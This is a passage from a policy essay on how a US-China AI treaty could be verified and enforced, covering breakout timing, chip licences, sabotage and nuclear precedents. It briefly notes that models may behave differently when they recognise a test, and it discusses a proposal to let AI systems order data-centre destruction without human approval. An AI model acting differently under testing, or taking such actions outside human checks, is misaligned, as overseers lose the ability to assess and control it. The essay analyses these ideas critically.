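Daley's main argument is that in AI, progress on one verification problem can make another worse. If inspectors get better at analysing power records, they will catch more violations, but they can also infer more about when a laboratory trains its models, especially if they combine the records with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected state has to consider what a rival might learn from the same records years later, so it hands over less. That leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

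His historical example is the dispute over a complete nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also chances to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept rather than a scientific finding. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

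A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents of a complete test ban stressed the assumptions that made it easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden AI training run inspectors must be able to detect.

The test-ban history is good evidence that politics decides how much verification is enough, but weaker evidence that better monitoring makes agreement harder. That effect is plausible but has not been measured. Joint technical work helped in the longer run. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system.

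The natural reply to Coe and Vaynman is to design checks that reveal less. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run agreed code on private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. The pass-or-fail version of re-computation has the same aim. Daley would also let the inspected state audit what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this property "filterability" and says it is still conjecture that AI monitoring could achieve it against a hostile state. Filterability would not stop an intelligence agency from combining the permitted answers with what it already knew.

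Other proposals involve much more exposure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This avoids years of waiting for new devices, but Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse this kind of access. Plan A would make AI research public, which would leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal, but the United States would lose much of its lead.

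Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve Chinese and Western researchers, including Shih and Song, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) through the Safe AI Forum. They discuss three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight (such as inspectors inside a company), proof (such as a cryptographic demonstration) and infrastructure (such as monitoring equipment in a data centre). A state could then use the more revealing methods only where the others leave too much doubt. The researchers say some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Their paper shows that Chinese and Western specialists can work on the problem together, but it does not commit either government to anything.

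### Who doubts it, and why

Several people who want more cooperation doubt that verification is ready. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), an exchange with Anton Leicht, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Singer still wants governments and companies to invest in it.

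In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University similarly argues that the United States and China should build verification first and let trust follow, as in the Cold War. Dong's doubts are about testing the models themselves, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong also says that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Making an American system more accurate would not meet that objection, though designing one jointly might.

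In September, Amodei proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei did not include verification among the reasons, which were the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and a belief that companies can build it safely.

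On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should not pause alone but should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei rated the chances of the two countries agreeing to such a pause, and particularly of keeping it in place for long, as "very low", and added "but we should try". Amodei considers a looser slowdown more realistic, combining regulation in democracies, export controls against China and some negotiated restraint.

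The most prominent refusals have little to do with verification. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because the United States was "leading China on AI" and should stay ahead, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the Chinese foreign ministry, dismissed the companies' calls as "fearmongering". Feith wants to preserve the American advantage in compute through export controls, and the Senate testimony does not discuss a treaty. Better sensors would not resolve these objections, although a government that disliked a treaty for other reasons could still cite gaps in verification to reject it.

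Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Even perfect inspection would not make such a deal attractive to Beijing. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, is more hopeful, arguing in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries can restrain themselves without trust if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Singer thinks China's refusal in September probably reflected the state of its relations with the United States, and that its position could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

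## What could be done about a violation

If the United States or China caught the other breaking an AI treaty, no outside body could enforce it. Each can veto action by the UN Security Council, and no court can compel either of them to comply. A treaty between them would hold only if each could hurt the other badly enough to deter cheating, or could protect itself once the other had started.

The most obvious protection is for the complying side to resume its own AI development, which would threaten a small covert project because the complying side has far more chips. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview about Plan A, the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a hidden cluster to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main projects to get there in a few months. But governments that signed a treaty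 because they feared losing control of AI would hardly want to answer a violation with a faster race, so they would need another threat that could work in time.

### How much time there is

A response comes soon enough only if

time to detect + time to agree on the evidence + time for the response to work < breakout time

A state that trains models on a small stock of hidden chips might need three years to reach a dangerous capability, while one that switches its large declared data centres to forbidden work might need six months. These durations are illustrative.

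| Months | Hidden chips, sanctions | Declared data centres, sanctions | Declared data centres, chips disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| To agree on the evidence | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| For the response to work | 12 | 12 | less than 1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | less than 4 |
| Breakout time | 36 | 6 | 6 |

Sanctions are just quick enough in the first case but far too slow in the second, where the response has to work within three months.

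If AI makes the violator's research s times faster, breakout time is divided by s, while inspectors and diplomats still work at roughly their old speed. A speed-up of 1.2 would eliminate the margin in the first case. At a speed-up of 3, the hidden project would finish after 12 months, about when the other parties first noticed it. AI might help analysts read the evidence faster, but it probably wouldn't help governments decide much faster.

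Another problem with Plan A is that if the deal broke down after years of adding hardware, everyone would race with far more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes runaway AI research about five times faster. With 100 times the compute by 2033, the research would be 25 times faster, so a year's work would take about two weeks. With 10,000 times by 2040, it would take less than a day. In Kokotajlo's own, milder example, a year shrinks to perhaps a month by 2033, but few of the responses below would work within a month either.

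A halt could also leave too little time to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might break out quickly if existing chips stay in use, and that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Their draft would still keep the chips but let the executive council cap annual chip production.

### When the evidence is in dispute

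Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the executive council orders a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In theory, inspectors could enter about a week after the first complaint.

However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly gets round this by giving both countries all the inspectors' data, unfiltered, and letting each decide for itself whether the other has complied.

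The parties also need a rule for what happens to the suspect work while a dispute is unresolved. Letting it continue rewards a cheat for delaying, but stopping it allows a rival to shut down an honest data centre just by raising doubts. The draft leans towards stopping the work. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner has to switch the chips off until the inspectors can. This is expensive for an honest owner, but it is reversible.

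False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. Suppose inspectors assess 500 data centres a year and wrongly flag 1% of them, while a real violation happens once a decade. Over ten years they would raise 50 false alarms and at most one true one. How a government should treat an alarm depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that the violation is real, responding makes sense when

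p × cost of missing a violation > (1 − p) × cost of responding by mistake

If missing a violation would be nine times as harmful as a mistaken response, a 10% probability of a violation is enough to justify responding. If a mistaken response could start a war as bad as the violation, the government needs a probability of at least 50%. Evidence too weak to justify an attack can therefore still justify an inspection or a temporary shutdown.

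### Trade penalties and chip cut-offs

Either the United States or China could impose trade penalties quickly and without anyone's permission. Simon Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with severe trade restrictions to get it to agree to a mutual slowdown. They propose this as a way to reach a deal, but the United States could also keep the threat in reserve in case China violated it.

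China can restrict trade too. In 2025 it limited exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and then agreed a truce with the United States. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of such disruption was already weakening American chip controls, and that Washington was getting little in return. A state that believed it was months from a decisive lead might also accept heavy economic losses. Trade penalties seem better suited to early or minor violations, when the violator has less to gain by continuing.

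Cutting off chips is more targeted, but it affects only future supply. The violator keeps its existing chips, which typically last a few years. Cutting off chip-making equipment works even more slowly, but its effects last longer. The draft is therefore stricter about equipment. Parties could normally sell each other chips, but each sale of equipment would need the council's consensus.

The United States and its allies have much more to withhold here than China does. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a ban on all sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind. A cut-off would still hurt China, but less each year as its own industry grows. Washington also cannot threaten to stop sales it already blocks, so to use chips as a penalty it would first have to sell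 more of them, which would give China more computing power if the treaty failed.

It is unclear which way American policy on chip export controls will go. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls or repeal them, because smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unable to say where its chips are. China might then be unable to prove that it was complying with a treaty, even if it wanted to.

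### Chips that need a licence

A chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly receives a new code signed with a secret key. Withholding the code would disable a whole data centre without an attack. Unlike a sales ban, it would also affect chips already installed.

The main question is who holds the keys. If n parties hold keys and each renewal needs m signatures, then n − m + 1 refusals will stop the chips. If the United States and China must both sign, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. That makes punishment quick, but it also lets a government shut down chips in a dispute over tariffs. If three of five council members must sign, stopping the chips takes three refusals. This protects against abuse, but a council member that violates the treaty can keep its chips running with the support of two allies on the council. Scher and colleagues mention both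 mutual kill switches and a multilateral licence as possible additions to their draft.

The licence period also matters, because a violator can keep computing until its last code expires. A monthly licence could expire too late to stop a two-week breakout. A daily licence would cut off the violator sooner, but a network failure or a lost key could then halt legitimate services too. Chips already in use have no such lock unless someone retrofits one, and a covert project would use chips without it. A state preparing to break out would try to disable the lock in advance.

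### Sabotage and military force

A state can also attack the project itself. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would do this with or without a treaty, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes. "Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends clear warnings at each level of escalation and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

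In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals cannot observe each other well enough for this. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might count every chip correctly but miss a new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and be spread over many laboratories. A government with these fears might attack first, especially if it thought its rival was reasoning the same way. Arnold still considers MAIM a useful starting point, and wants states to track more than hardware and agree on clear thresholds for action.

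Under a treaty, inspectors at declared sites could tell a cloud service from a training run, so false alarms should be rarer. They would be less help with a secret algorithm or a hidden site. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop progress. An attacker can destroy a building, but the developers may have copies of the model elsewhere.

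The institute's own draft treaty nevertheless includes sabotage, as the last of several escalating responses. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state with credible evidence may also take such action by itself, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The attacker has to name its target publicly, say what would end the attack, and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

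The weakest part of the proposed treaty is the clause calling strikes on a violator unprovocative. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, as China and the United States do. It is hard to imagine either country accepting a missile strike on its own territory because it had signed that clause. Against each other, they could more plausibly use covert cyberattacks, which might delay the violator by weeks or months.

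### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A is meant to let each country punish the other without attacking its homeland. Each would give the other power over its new data centres, an arrangement AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo recommends both using chips that need codes from the rival, as described above, and building the data centres in third countries near the rival. In his example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites, though the staff there would probably destroy the chips first. Both countries would keep their older data centres, leaving them with roughly the hardware they had before the deal.

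Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, before the defector had copied its new models and methods to safety. It doubts even more that a government would choose to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from striking first. Here the same fear would stop the victim from punishing the violator, because it would lose its own data centres in return. It would go ahead only if

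probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > loss of its own data centres

The right-hand side grows every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. Forethought adds that the defector could quickly rebuild unless the victim also destroyed its chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would cut its compute from over half of America's to a tenth. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and America has 35%, but China has only 8% of the protected pre-deal stocks and America has 80%.

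Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and wants it to be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. States would then use the threat only against something that truly frightened them, and handle lesser violations by ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo also accepts that this could fail. A future American president might be convinced that a path to superintelligence was safe, and other countries might be unsure but not dare to stop it.

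Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone had checked it. Forethought also suggests stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly, at least at first. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Stopping chip production still seems the safer starting point for enforcement, because it relies less on someone being willing to destroy data centres later.

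### Two precedents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors' right to visit former missile factories lasted thirteen years and lapsed before the serious dispute began. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. The United States was slow to reveal details that might expose its sources, and did not publicly identify the missile until 2017. When Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, the United States replied that looking at the canister could not establish the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

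The parties thus spent five years trying to agree on the evidence, the second term of the timing condition, and never did. The United States could tolerate this delay because the missile did not threaten its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a race to superintelligence, five years might be far too long. But an AI treaty could give inspectors better evidence, since re-computation could settle some disputes about declared sites in days.

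The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows a better way to decide on a penalty. The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Once a participant formally complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would let the sanctions return instead of blocking them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany formally complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections.

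The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days, but the Europeans waited six years to use it, partly because they hoped to save the deal. By then Iran's breakout time had shrunk to weeks, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites. The bombing may have delayed the programme, but it also made the programme harder to verify, because Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

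An AI treaty could copy the Iran nuclear deal's automatic penalty, so that a violator would need the other parties' agreement to escape it. Enforcing the penalty would be much harder. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions on Iran, which has a mid-sized economy. Sanctions on China or the United States would require most countries to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

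### States outside the treaty

One American complaint about the missile treaty was that China had never joined and could build the banned weapons freely. An AI treaty would face the same complaint about any capable country that stayed out.

The draft's main remedy is to control supply. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the treaty, and could also stop those countries from renting chips remotely. Members would get chips under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join. This could work well for some time, because most states cannot make advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. But the two great powers would need the cooperation of both suppliers'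 governments, and chips that outsiders had bought before the treaty would keep working.

Sanctions and Protective Actions would also apply to states outside the treaty, including those that had left. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite UN sanctions.

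The United States and China together could put enormous pressure on most countries, so enforcement against them looks easier than enforcement between the two powers, though the two might still disagree about punishing a friend. Plan A would create a different difficulty as other powers caught up. Forethought considers where Europe's data centres should go and says that if some were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could destroy all of them alone, and Europe and China could together attempt a breakout that the United States could not stop.
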